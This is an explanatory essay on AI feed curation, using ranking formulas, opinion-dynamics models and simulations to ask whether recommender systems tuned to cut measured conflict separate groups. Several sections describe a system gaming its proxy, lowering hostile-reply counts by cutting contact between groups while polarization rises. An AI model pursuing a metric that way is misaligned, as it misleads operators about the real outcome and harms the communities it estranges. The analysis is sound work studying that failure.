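# Should AI content curation reduce contact between groups to lower measured conflict?

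## What feeds select, and what counts as contact and conflict

AI content curation is the automatic choice and ordering of posts, videos and news for each user of an online platform. The software that does this, called a recommender system, affects how often members of one party, religion or ethnic community come across members of another. In an imaginary city, two communities that distrust each other use the same popular platform, and its operators set the recommender system to reduce hostile exchanges. A month later, hostile replies have fallen by half, and posts from the other community have dropped from one in five of those a typical resident sees to one in fifty. The system reduced hostile exchanges by showing the communities less of each other, although no engineer had asked for that.

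The residents may well have had a more pleasant month, but people who study feeds, prejudice and civil conflict disagree about whether the residents will trust each other more or less in ten years.

### How a feed is ranked

Facebook and X build their feeds in much the same way. The system starts by gathering candidate posts. On Facebook these come from friends, followed pages and joined groups, and a quick first model cuts them to about 500, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026. X mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a search model finds elsewhere on the platform. A larger model then predicts how this particular user will react to each candidate: the chance of a like, a reply, a click, a block and so on. The documentation that X released with its code in May 2026 lists 15 such actions. The system multiplies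 each chance by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight X gives that action. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights.

Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of that release, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The report weight is so large because reports are rare. It multiplies the tiny predicted chance of a report, so the popular reading that one actual report cancels 468 actual likes is wrong.

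A worked example shows what the weights do. Suppose two posts compete for a place in one resident's feed (the probabilities are invented, the weights are X's). A friend from the resident's own community wrote post A. The model predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report:

0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.077

A stranger from the other community wrote post B, and it makes the resident angry. The model predicts a 2% chance of a like, a 6% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report:

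0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.06 − 234 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.193

X multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75, which brings post B down to about 0.145, still nearly twice post A's score. The formula has a single entry for replies, so an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one.

Something like this seems to have happened on X. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. Replies made up only 6.8% of the users' interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But people tended to reply to posts that clashed with their own values, and the feed appeared to be shaped more by those replies than by more common signals such as likes. The study was observational and the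 feed has changed since, so it is better evidence of how a formula that favors replies behaves than of what X shows people now.

X made one of those changes in July 2026. For original posts by mutual followers (people who follow each other), it added a bonus of 15 to the reply weight, raising it from 5 to 20. In the example, if the resident and the friend follow each other, post A now scores about 0.227 and overtakes post B. Nikita Bier, X's head of product at the time, later said that the change cut "ragebait", posts that draw attention by provoking anger, by an order of magnitude. The new rule doesn't refer to communities, but in a divided city most mutual followers would probably come from the same side, so a rule that moves arguments down the resident's feed would also move down posts from the other community.

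### What platforms say they rank for

Meta says that Facebook orders posts by how valuable and relevant each user will find them. It lists predictions such as whether the user will scroll past a post, open it in full screen, follow a link and stay on the linked site, or interact with a friend. Meta presents the list as partial, and no item on it concerns conflict or division. Meta says separately that its systems remove or demote content that draws negative interactions or looks objectionable under its rules. These measures apply to individual posts and don't set a target for relations between groups.

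X's formula comes closer, through its penalties. In December 2026 Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* listed the current weights as −58.8 for a mute, −55.72 for "not interested", −31.2 for a block and still −234 for a report. Mick is an X user who goes through each code release with an AI model's help, so this is an outsider's reading. Mick also found a rule named "negativity", which X had built but not switched on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if its reposts exceeded 7% of its likes, or if people clicked its links unusually often.

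Companies cite calmer conversation as a reason for particular changes. Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) quotes Bier explaining the July change by saying that replies had come to feel "like a battleground with people you don't recognize". Bluesky's *Progress Update* describes a similar plan for its smaller network, which is to map "social neighborhoods" and show replies from nearby people first, so that misunderstandings are less likely. Meta, X and Bluesky don't say that they rank posts to reduce conflict between groups, so the operators of the imaginary city go a step further. The step is not large, though, because X and Bluesky both try to reduce hostility by favoring familiar people, and people in a divided society are least familiar with those on the other side.

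### Exposure, contact and segregation

Intergroup exposure means seeing posts by or about members of another group, whether or not any exchange follows. Intergroup contact means interaction between members of different groups, in person or online, such as when a resident answers a post from the other community and its author writes back. Segregation is the degree to which groups live apart or spend their time online apart. A ranking system controls exposure directly but affects contact only indirectly, because showing a post makes a conversation possible without starting one.

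The words "or about" matter because a resident may see no posts by the other community and a dozen a day about it, all from accounts on the resident's own side and most of them unflattering. That resident has heavy exposure to the other community but no contact with it. A platform that tracked only who wrote each post would record two separate populations. It would also have to track the subjects of posts to detect how much residents read about the other community.

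In *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, a survey of how computer scientists measure these things, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish structural isolation (users sit in clusters with few links between them), content-based isolation (the feed shows skewed or repetitive material) and interactional isolation (people engage mainly with the like-minded). A platform can change one without changing the others. For example, it could add the other community's posts to every feed without changing who is friends with whom. Wang and colleagues also stress that exposure differs from preference, meaning what people like or click. A resident who never clicks on the other community's posts may dislike them or may never have seen one, and researchers cannot tell which from a record of clicks.

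### What counts as conflict

A system can reduce only what it can count. Measured conflict is whatever a given system counts as conflict, and the choice of measure matters more than it may seem. These are the usual ones:

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | Usual period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile replies | Replies that reviewers or software label hostile | Contempt that people express only among their own side | Hours to weeks |
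| Toxicity scores | How rude or abusive a text looks to a language model | Politely worded scaremongering; the history that makes a mild phrase a threat | Seconds for one post, weeks for an average |
| User reports | Complaints to the platform | Offence that nobody reports; the difference between a sincere complaint and a campaign | Days to weeks |
| Feeling thermometers | Survey answers about warmth towards a group | What people do, as opposed to what they tell a survey | Weeks to months |
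| Incidents of violence | Attacks, riots and deaths in police or press records | Fear and hatred that have not yet turned violent; how far the platform contributed | Months to years |

The first three measures come from a platform's own records within days and at almost no cost, so they are the natural choice for an automatic system that needs constant feedback. They are also the measures that separation can distort most. Two people who never see each other cannot trade insults or report each other, so a low count can mean either that a city is at peace or that its halves have stopped speaking. The counts also don't distinguish a feud from a fierce argument that a city needs to have.

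Feeling thermometers, survey scales from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) with 50 as neutral, avoid part of the problem because people can rate groups they never meet. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the rival party 25 has a gap of 55. The gap can shrink because people warm to the other side or because they cool towards their own. If that person lowers their own party's rating to 70, the gap falls to 45, even though they like the rival party no better than before.

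Surveys of this kind are slow by platform standards. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables* sets out the measurements for a research competition in which teams submitted alternative ranking systems. It schedules the thermometer questions at the start, after two months and after four months, which is long for a feed experiment but very short for a relationship between two communities. Meanwhile, software scores the toxicity of the posts that people write and engage with.

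### What counts as cohesion

Social cohesion means that trust, cooperation and ties between groups last for years. No single measure captures it, so researchers combine several. Surveys ask whether most people can be trusted, and how unwilling people are to accept members of another group as neighbours, friends or family, which is called social distance. Some researchers run games in which players decide whether to share real money with a stranger from the other group. Others count mixed friendships, marriages and business partnerships. Survey questions cost little but record only what people say. Mixed marriages are hard to fake, but it takes a generation for their number to change.

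Feed research has little of this. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge includes one question on general trust and one on how comfortable people would be with close friends from the other party. Both are secondary outcomes with no preregistered prediction, and both are asked on the same four-month schedule. Timing is a wider problem in recommender design. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) observes that individual values often play out over shorter periods than societal ones, and that designers struggled with long-term outcomes even where the operator had money at stake, as when a subscription service wants to keep its customers. Such a service can at least see when customers cancel, but a platform gets no comparable signal when two neighbourhoods stop trusting each other.

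Studies in this field report their results on many different scales, so researchers compare them by converting effects into standard deviations. A standard deviation (σ) is the typical spread of an outcome. Suppose residents of the city rate the other community at 40 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of residents fall between 20 and 60. A change to the feed that raises the average by 2 degrees has an effect of 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1σ. That is like a resident who started exactly in the middle moving past 4 of every 100 others. Because the effect in σ also depends on the spread, the same 2 degrees would be 0.2σ in a city with a standard deviation of 10. An effect in σ doesn't measure how long the change lasted.

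The platform's operators now have to decide what to do about the feeds that have drifted apart. Those who favour less exposure would leave the feeds apart because they think hostile groups do each other less harm when they meet less often. Those who favour more contact would bring the communities back together because they expect cooperation between members of different groups to reduce prejudice over time. A more technical camp would change the kind of exposure, so that residents see posts that people on both sides value and fewer that set them against each other. Others reject the operators' original instruction. They think a low conflict score is the wrong goal because a society can be quiet and still be unjust or estranged.

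## How lowering a conflict score can lead a system to separate groups

Suppose members of two communities encounter each other 1,000 times a week on a platform, and 5% of these encounters turn hostile (all numbers here are invented). The platform counts 50 hostile incidents a week. Then its operators change the ranking. There are now only 200 encounters a week, 10% of them turn hostile, and the count falls to 20.

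hostile incidents = encounters × hostile share

before: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50

after: 200 × 0.10 = 20

The conflict score has improved by 60%, but each encounter is now twice as likely to turn hostile. The score would have improved as long as fewer than 50 of the 200 remaining encounters, or 25%, turned hostile, because there were 50 hostile encounters before.

The same calculation applies to the imaginary city, where hostile replies halved while posts from the other community became a tenth as common. If residents read as many posts as before, and all the hostile replies were between the two communities, then each remaining post from the other community drew, on average, five times as many hostile replies as before.

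An automatic system could learn to separate groups without being told to. A ranking formula like X's puts a negative weight on the predicted chance of a hostile reply. The prediction model learns from past replies that posts from the other community draw more hostility, so the formula ranks those posts lower. The model can infer the communities from language, district and the accounts a person follows, so it needs no labels for them. Reducing the share of exchanges between groups that are hostile is harder, because the system would have to find out which posts start a civil exchange between people who distrust each other. It gets little data on this once it has stopped showing them each other's posts.

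Operators could score the share of encounters between groups that are hostile, instead of the number of hostile encounters. That would remove the reward for reducing contact overall, but the system might then keep only the safest encounters. For example, a city whose communities exchanged only recipes would score extremely well.

This arithmetic leaves out any change in residents' attitudes toward the other community. If those attitudes stay the same, fewer encounters just mean fewer quarrels. Any long-run harm depends on whether and how people's opinions change when they see less of each other, and estimating that requires a model of how people influence one another.

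### How opinions spread in the Friedkin–Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published such a model in 1990, and researchers who study feeds and polarization still use it widely. Every person in it has two opinions on some issue, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The innate opinion $s_i$ is what person $i$ would think in isolation, and it never changes. The expressed opinion $z_i$ is what other people see. At each step, everyone averages their own innate opinion with the opinions that their contacts expressed one step earlier. If person $i$ has $n$ contacts, numbered from 1 to $n$, the rule is

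$$\text{new } z_i = \frac{s_i + w_{i1} z_1 + w_{i2} z_2 + \dots + w_{in} z_n}{1 + w_{i1} + w_{i2} + \dots + w_{in}}$$

The tie weight $w_{ij}$ measures how much $i$ and $j$ interact. On a platform, it can stand for how often one sees the other's posts. If a resident has an innate opinion of 1 and two contacts, each with a tie weight of 1, who express 0 and −1, the resident's next expressed opinion is the average, (1 + 0 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0. Everyone updates at the same time, and after enough rounds the opinions settle, usually at different values because each person's innate opinion is included in every update.

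Two totals describe where people's opinions end up. Polarization measures the spread of opinions across the whole population. It is the sum of everyone's squared distance from the average opinion. Disagreement counts only pairs of people who have a tie. It is the sum of the squared differences between their expressed opinions, each multiplied by the weight of the tie. Two people at opposite ends of the scale who never interact therefore add a lot to polarization and nothing to disagreement. A count of hostile replies also misses the distance between them.

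### An administrator who minimizes disagreement

Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, added a "network administrator" to this model to represent the recommender system. First, the users' opinions settle under the current tie weights. The administrator then treats those opinions as fixed and changes the weights to minimize disagreement. These two steps repeat until neither the opinions nor the weights change.

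With a free hand the administrator would cut every tie, since a network without ties has no disagreement. Chitra and Musco therefore imposed two constraints:

$$\lVert W - \overline{W} \rVert_F < \epsilon\, \lVert \overline{W} \rVert_F \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = \sum_j \overline{W}_{ij} \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $\overline{W}$ is the original table of tie weights and $W$ is the new one. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so $\epsilon$ caps the total change as a fraction of the original network. The other condition keeps each person's total interaction constant. On a feed, this means people spend as much time on the platform as before and make up for any interaction lost with some contacts by interacting more with others.

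Chitra and Musco, who had commercial platforms in mind, used low disagreement as a stand-in for engagement because they assumed people like to see what they agree with. That stand-in looks doubtful, since the X users in the previous section tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values. But the administrator is still a good model of a platform whose operators have set it to reduce conflict, which is the case at issue here.

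Chitra and Musco ran the process on two small samples of real users. The Twitter sample had 548 people and 3,638 ties, from the debate over Delhi's 2013 legislative assembly election. The Reddit sample had 556 people who posted in the politics forum, with 8,969 ties between people who had also posted in the same two other forums. Software estimated each person's opinion from the sentiment of their posts, and Chitra and Musco worked backwards from those estimates to the innate opinions. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5, polarization rose by a factor of around 700 on Reddit and around 60 on Twitter.

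Polarization as defined here cannot exceed the number of people in the network, so if it rose 700-fold among 556 Reddit users, it must have started below 0.8 out of a possible 556, which is close to unanimity. With such a low starting point, the multiple is a poor guide to how far apart the users ended up. The reported multiples also vary. The preprint's introduction mentions a rise of more than 40-fold when the administrator changes 40% of the tie weight, and the charts in Chitra and Musco's workshop slides for the same paper are labeled 200× for Reddit and 30× for Twitter. All of these are increases, so the direction of the change is safer to rely on than its size.

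On Reddit, disagreement also rose for every $\epsilon$ below 0.7, even though it was the only thing the administrator was minimizing. Li and Zhao (2021), in their review of the field, *Evaluation and Control of Opinion Polarization and Disagreement*, describe disagreement as shrinking while polarization rises, but this doesn't match the preprint's account of the Reddit runs. The simpler case worked out below shows how a process that minimizes disagreement at every step can end with more of it.

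Chitra and Musco also found a small change that prevented nearly all of the rise in polarization. They added a penalty to the quantity that the administrator minimizes, equal to a constant $\gamma$ times the sum of the squared tie weights. This sum is larger when a person's attention is concentrated on fewer contacts. If a person spreads 10 units of attention evenly over five contacts, the sum is 5 × 2² = 20, but if all 10 go to one contact, it is 10² = 100. The penalty so discourages the administrator from narrowing anyone's feed to a few agreeable people. The slides compare it to a news feed that shows a random story from a random friend. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, polarization rose by at most 4% in either network, however large $\epsilon$ was.

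Disagreement also rose, by at most 5%, which Chitra and Musco present as a minor drawback. This result is slightly awkward for a platform that wants less conflict, because the administrator was trying to lower disagreement and it ended up slightly higher. The penalty seems to work largely by stopping the administrator from pursuing its goal. That makes it a useful guard against a bad objective, but it would disappoint operators who hoped for a calmer city.

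### Two groups, worked by hand

The reason for this is easier to see in a simpler case that Chitra and Musco also analysed, which can be solved by hand. In two groups of equal size, everyone in one group has an innate opinion of 1, and everyone in the other has −1. Each person has ties with a total weight of $x$ to the other group and $a$ to their own.

Since all members of a group are in the same position, they all end up expressing the same opinion: $z$ in one group and $-z$ in the other. Putting this into the update rule gives

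$$z = \frac{1 + a z - x z}{1 + a + x}$$

Multiply both sides by the denominator. The term $az$ then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves $z(1 + 2x) = 1$, or

$$z = \frac{1}{2x+1}$$

The average opinion is 0, so polarization per person is simply $z^2$. For disagreement, ties within a group contribute nothing, because both ends express the same opinion. A tie across the divide joins people who are $2z$ apart, and squaring that gives $4z^2$. Each person has $x$ such ties and shares each of them with someone else, so disagreement per person is $x \times 4z^2 \div 2 = 2xz^2$. Written out in full:

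$$\text{polarization} = \frac{1}{(2x+1)^2} \qquad \text{disagreement} = \frac{2x}{(2x+1)^2}$$

| Cross-group ties per person ($x$) | Opinions expressed | Polarization per person | Disagreement per person | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and −1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 and −0.83 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 and −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 and −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

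Polarization falls all the way down the table. Disagreement rises and then falls, because contact has two effects on it. More ties mean more places where people can disagree, and they also bring opinions closer together. The extra places matter more while ties are scarce, and the convergence matters more once they are common. The changeover comes at $x = 0.5$, where disagreement peaks at 0.25. (With $u = 2x$, disagreement is $u/(1+u)^2$, whose slope is $(1-u)/(1+u)^3$, and that is zero at $u = 1$.)

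What a system does depends on the starting value of $x$. A system might change $x$ slightly, wait for opinions to settle, and keep the change if disagreement has fallen. It would keep adding contact in a city with $x$ above 0.5, but below 0.5 it would cut contact until none was left. A system that could set $x$ to any value would set it to zero, since that is the only value at which disagreement disappears. A divided city, where the communities already have few ties, is the kind of place that starts below 0.5.

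The hump also means that two very different cities can have the same disagreement. Disagreement is 0.16 both in a well-connected city at $x = 2$ and in a divided one at $x = 0.125$, but polarization is 0.04 in the first and 0.64 in the second, sixteen times as high. Operators who watched only disagreement could not tell which city they had.

Chitra and Musco's administrator judges each change before opinions have settled, which makes things worse. Suppose $x$ starts at 2, above the value where disagreement peaks, with disagreement at 0.16. The administrator halves $x$ to 1. Residents still express their old opinions, so disagreement immediately drops to 0.08. Over time they hear less from the other side, their opinions drift apart, and disagreement settles at 0.22, higher than at the start. The administrator responds by cutting $x$ to 0.5, and disagreement falls to 0.11 but later settles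 at 0.25. Another cut, to 0.1, lowers it to 0.05 before it settles at 0.14. Each cut appeared to work at first, but disagreement ends only a little lower than it started, while polarization has risen from 0.04 to 0.69.

This is probably what happened on Reddit: the administrator's limited powers moved the network up the hump but not past its peak. The same could happen on a real platform, where hostile replies can be counted within days but opinions presumably take longer to change. A later section discusses the general problem of when early measurements can substitute for later outcomes, which statisticians call the problem of surrogates.

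In the two-group case, the weight of ties within each group, $a$, dropped out of the algebra, so it makes no difference in this model whether the platform replaces lost contact with more posts from people's own side. Polarization depends on the square of $2x + 1$, so a network with modest contact can look close to consensus but polarize quickly if contact falls. Reducing $x$ from 2 to 0.5 multiplies polarization by about six. Chitra and Musco call such near-consensus "fragile consensus". They proved that large random networks with two such communities very probably behave the same way, to within a constant factor.

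### Adding polarization to the score

The problem in the two-group case comes from scoring disagreement alone. The sum of polarization and disagreement, shown in the last column of the table, is $1/(2x+1)$, which falls whenever contact increases.

This holds far more generally. Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, studied what happens when a platform suggests a new connection and two people accept it. They use "conflict" to mean polarization plus disagreement. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, they proved, a new tie of weight 1 between persons $i$ and $j$ changes that sum by

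$$-\frac{(z_i - z_j)^2}{1 + d_{ij}}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the opinions the two expressed beforehand and $d_{ij}$ is a measure, never negative, of how far apart they sit in the network. The expression can't be positive. An added tie never raises the sum, whoever the two people are, and by the same token removing a tie never lowers it. A system scored on both quantities would have nothing to gain from separating anyone.

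However, a platform can't easily adopt that score. It can count hostile replies in its own records, but polarization includes differences between people who never interact, which a log of interactions doesn't contain. The operators would have to survey residents or estimate opinions from posts, as Chitra and Musco's software did, and then trust the estimates enough to base curation decisions on them.

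The formula also shows which ties help most. The numerator grows with the difference in opinion, so linking people who already agree achieves nothing. The denominator grows with distance in the network, so the best candidates are people who disagree but are already close in the network, such as two people who share a friend. Wang and Kleinberg illustrated this with a simulated network of two clusters, each of 100 people, joined by two bridging groups of 10. New ties between the clusters reduced the expected sum much more than new ties within one of them, and the reduction was largest where the bridging group was densely connected.

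That is encouraging for platforms, because people are also more likely to accept a suggested contact from nearby circles. Wang and Kleinberg tested 13 methods of choosing ties on the Reddit and Twitter data. They held back 100 real ties, mixed in pairs of people who had no tie, and measured how much of the best possible reduction in conflict each method achieved. Results varied widely. On Reddit, one method based on neural networks reached up to 95% in the easiest version of the test, while a classic method based on the share of contacts two people have in common mostly stayed below 20%. Some, but not all, of the methods that were better at finding real ties were also better at reducing conflict. A method built only to reduce conflict found hardly any real ties, although the few it found were very effective.

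Wang and Kleinberg then raise a problem with their own measure. Earlier work on the model defined a person's unhappiness as the disagreement with their contacts plus the squared distance between their expressed and innate opinions. This definition assumes that people find it stressful to argue with friends and to say something other than what they think. Summed over everyone, polarization, disagreement and unhappiness add up to a total that depends on people's innate opinions and not on the ties between them. So if a platform lowers conflict by rearranging ties, it raises unhappiness by exactly as much.

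In the two-group case, unhappiness per person is zero when the groups are completely apart and 0.8 when $x = 2$. Taken at face value, this is an argument for separation, since residents who never meet the other side don't quarrel or have to hold back their views. Wang and Kleinberg leave the paradox open. Much depends on whether the gap between innate and expressed opinion measures stress. A person persuaded by a neighbour and a person shouted into silence by one might both move from 1 to 0.2, and the model does not distinguish between them. Chitra and Musco's slides give an example of the second kind, a person who is wholly conservative inside but expresses milder views because of social pressure.

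If people's opinions do move this way, polarization is low in well-connected networks partly because people express views closer to their neighbours' than the ones they hold. Innate opinions never change in this model, so the agreement lasts only as long as the ties do. The model also doesn't represent trust. Two neighbours can disagree about a road for thirty years and still lend each other tools, and two people with identical views can belong to communities that fear each other. The results show how using a conflict score can affect opinions, but not how it affects social cohesion.

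### When exposure pushes people apart

Everything so far assumes that people who see each other's opinions move closer together. Wang and Kleinberg defend their choice of model partly by citing a survey that found it was the only model of opinion change whose predictions had been confirmed by a sustained series of experiments with human subjects. But several of the experiments they list studied groups making decisions together, and committee members have reasons to converge that strangers from rival communities may lack.

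In *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes*, Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest (2021) built a model without that assumption. In their Attraction-Repulsion Model, people move towards others with similar political positions and away from those with dissimilar ones. They observe that most earlier models combined attraction with a tendency to interact with similar people, and had no repulsion.

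In a simple invented example, contact brings two residents together or pushes them apart depending on how far apart their opinions start. When they read each other's posts, each moves towards the other by a tenth of the gap if their opinions are less than 1 apart, and away by a tenth of the gap if they are more than 1 apart. Residents at 0.3 and −0.3 have a gap of 0.6, so they move to 0.24 and −0.24 and continue to converge. Residents at 0.6 and −0.6 have a gap of 1.2, so they move to 0.72 and −0.72. The gap is now 1.44, and they keep moving apart with each further post until they reach the ends of the scale.

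Under this rule, hiding residents with distant views from each other would lower disagreement and limit polarization, so the shortcut would be good policy. Hiding residents with closer views from each other would still do harm, because their views would otherwise converge. Both changes would reduce hostile replies, so a conflict score can't be used to distinguish them. Whether separation helps depends on how far apart people's views must be for them to repel each other, and how many people are that far apart. Those numbers can't come from a model. A later section covers field experiments on whether real posts attract or repel readers.

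Attraction can also divide people if wider interaction changes whose opinions they move towards. In a hypothetical town, residents disagree about religion, football and a proposed road. At first, their religion doesn't predict their view of the road, because they pick up opinions about it from neighbours of different religions. Then a platform connects each resident with thousands of people of the same religion across the country, and residents start to take their opinions about roads from those people too. Everybody has moved towards the people they interact with, as the Friedkin–Johnsen model assumes, but the town's disagreements, which used to divide residents along different lines, now split them into the same two camps on every issue.

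Calling for wider exposure in general doesn't address this kind of sorting, which happened as the residents' exposure grew wider. Hiding the camps from each other would not undo the alignment either, and it would remove some of the local, mixed contact that had kept the quarrels from lining up. The important factor in this example is whether someone sees the same people on every issue.

### Simulated people made from language models

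In equation-based simulations, an opinion is a number, so a polite post and an insulting one with the same stance have the same effect. Some researchers have replaced the equations with language models, each playing a person who reads and writes text. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (2026), Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues gave each of 100 such agents an opinion, a degree of stubbornness and about five contacts, and had them post about remote work. At each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post, and every agent that received it reported whether its opinion had changed.

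In some runs, a recommender widened the audience, either by creating 200 extra ties before the start or by showing each post to four additional agents. Polarization, measured as the variance of opinions, ended at an average of 0.64 without recommendations and 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them, depending on the method. Part of the difference came from the greater number of exposures. When the researchers stopped each run after the same number of exposures, the averages with recommendations were 0.68 to 0.72.

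This result is weaker evidence against the view that connection reduces polarization than it first appears. The experiment mostly tested extra exposure to like-minded people, rather than exposure across a divide, because the recommender didn't pick the extra readers at random. One of its methods chose agents with many contacts in common, and the other also favored similar opinions. Much of the new exposure was therefore probably among agents who already agreed, and the number of exchanges that made an agent more extreme on a side it shared with the other agent rose in every condition. The largest amounts of recommendation sometimes led to less polarization than moderate amounts, possibly because they reached agents on the other side.

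The more relevant tests by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues looked at single exchanges between agents. After reading a post from the opposite side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27%, 40% or 31% of cases, depending on which of three language models played them. They were most likely to change their opinion when the writer was a moderate distance away, and much less likely when the two were at opposite extremes. When the researchers added a dismissive sentence to a post without changing its stance, the share of disagreeing agents who moved towards the writer fell from 53% to 27%. If people respond similarly, averaging and repulsion both happen, and the mixture depends on how far apart the writer and reader are and on the writer's tone.

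The researchers separately tested the claim that ties within a group make no difference. They set up two groups of 20 agents with opposite opinions, kept the chance of a tie between the groups constant, and varied the chance of a tie within them. Polarization followed a different path each time, so ties within a group did matter for these agents, even though the term for them had cancelled in the two-group algebra.

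In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) simulated hostility directly, rather than opinions about remote work. They put 25 language-model agents in a virtual town for three simulated days, divided them arbitrarily into Group A and Group B, and in many of the runs kept telling them that the other group threatened their safety, their traditions or both. The agents decided for themselves where to go and what to say, and another language model labelled their hostile acts. In a set of 160 runs, the researchers also varied whether the groups lived in separate parts of town and whether one group was four times the size of the other.

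Segregation clearly reduced the number of hostile acts across the town, but it didn't change the agents' attitudes, which the researchers tracked by asking them about trust, willingness to cooperate and similar matters. This resembles the opening arithmetic, where incidents fell but people's opinions of each other didn't improve. Agents in the segregated and unequal towns also had fewer opportunities to be hostile. About half of all interactions crossed group lines in the original 40 runs, where the groups were mixed and nearly equal in size, compared with less than a quarter in the later set.

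The reduction was uneven. Hostile acts became concentrated among members of the majority, especially under segregation, and targeted the few members of the minority. A platform that adds up incidents across a whole city would miss such a shift, because the total falls while the remaining incidents still target a small community. The finding comes from totals for each town. Estimates for individual agents were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

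Abdurahman and colleagues also found that agents who had more non-hostile contact with the other group in one hour committed fewer hostile acts in the next. Contact may have reduced hostility, but the study did not assign contact, so agents who were already less inclined to attack may also have mixed more.

Neither simulation is strong evidence on its own. Abdurahman and colleagues chose a version of Mistral because other language models either produced refusals when assigned hostile characters or left out the hostility altogether, so the amount of conflict in the town depends heavily on which company's model is used. Three simulated days are also far too short to show how segregation affects trust over years. Agents in the remote-work study had no memory from one post to the next. In both studies, the researchers set the ties or the housing themselves and did not include a recommender that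 learned to separate people because doing so improved its score. Chitra and Musco's administrator takes that step, and the newer simulations could test it.

### Has a real platform taken the shortcut?

None of this evidence comes from a live platform. Chitra and Musco changed tie weights in a computer simulation based on small samples of old posts, and the people who wrote those posts never saw a different feed. Their work shows that a system that minimizes disagreement can end up separating people if opinions change the way their model assumes. The models can't establish whether a deployed system has done so.

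There is some evidence that ranking can reduce how much groups see of each other. In their survey, Wang and colleagues cite large-scale research on Facebook in which users' own choices and the ranking algorithm both reduced how much people saw from the other political side. They describe the wider evidence as mixed, with some reviews finding both this narrowing and recommenders that kept what people saw diverse. But these studies cover ranking in general and don't isolate systems that pursue a conflict target, so they can't show that such a target caused the narrowing.

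To establish that, researchers would need to know what the operators had told the system to minimize, who saw whose posts before and after the feeds changed, and what happened to comparable users whose feeds stayed the same. Platforms have these records, but outsiders often can't get them. A lack of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that the shortcut is rare.

X's July 2026 bonus for posts by mutual followers may have worked by making conversations better, by leaving people with fewer strangers to argue with, or both. The drop in ragebait that X's head of product reported is compatible with either explanation. It would help to know how many posts from the other political side users saw before and after the change, and what share of those posts drew a hostile reply.

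## The case for keeping hostile groups apart, and the record of segregation and violence

A curation system designed to lower a conflict score can separate people without anyone intending it, but some scholars of civil war recommend separation deliberately. They study places where neighbours killed each other, and they think living apart is the safest option left in the worst of those places. Their evidence comes from wars and divided cities, and it is mixed even there.

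### Why intermingled groups may not feel safe

In *When All Else Fails*, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann recommends permanent separation only in the most extreme cases, where violence and mutual threats make mass killing almost certain. Kaufmann considers separation the lesser of two evils in those cases.

The argument, which Kaufmann first set out in 1996, starts from the claim that war hardens people's loyalties to their own side. Leaders rally their side with extreme nationalist rhetoric, and real atrocities deepen the divide. After that, few politicians will seek support from the other side, and hardly anyone will listen to those who do. A peace settlement that depends on shared parties or a shared government then has little support.

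The argument also relies on the security dilemma, political scientists' term for a situation in which whatever one group does to protect itself makes another less safe. In a village of 60 families from one group and 40 from another, with no police that both sides trust, the smaller group might buy rifles in case of attack. The larger group can't tell whether the rifles are for defence, so it buys even more. Neither side can protect itself by guarding a line, because its enemies live next door, and whichever side attacks first could drive out the other overnight. Even families that want peace therefore have a reason to strike early. Kaufmann concluded that a war under these conditions can't wind down until the groups live in separate areas that they can defend. On this view, outside forces should organize the move, since the fighters would otherwise carry it out themselves with much more bloodshed.

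This argument does not depend on prejudice. Two families could like each other and still have good reason to fear each other's militias, so a programme that made them like each other more would not remove the danger.

*Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, Sambanis's empirical critique of this school, quotes an older statement of the idea by the political scientist Donald Horowitz. Horowitz suggested that if groups can't live together in one state, perhaps they should live apart in several, even if that means moving populations. Sambanis finds this hard to argue with as worded. But partition would be easy to recommend only if peacemakers could measure beforehand how little room for compromise remained, and they have to decide without knowing that.

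*Ethnic Security Dilemma Regrets* (2015), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, questions whether mixing rival groups is what creates the danger. People who live among a rival group know they are exposed to revenge, which may deter them from starting violence, while a concentrated group has less to fear. In many of the classic cases, outsiders had to come in to set off the violence. The writer also thinks that groups compete mainly for control of the government, because governments commit most genocides. If so, moving people into separate districts would remove a restraint on violence without ending the competition for government.

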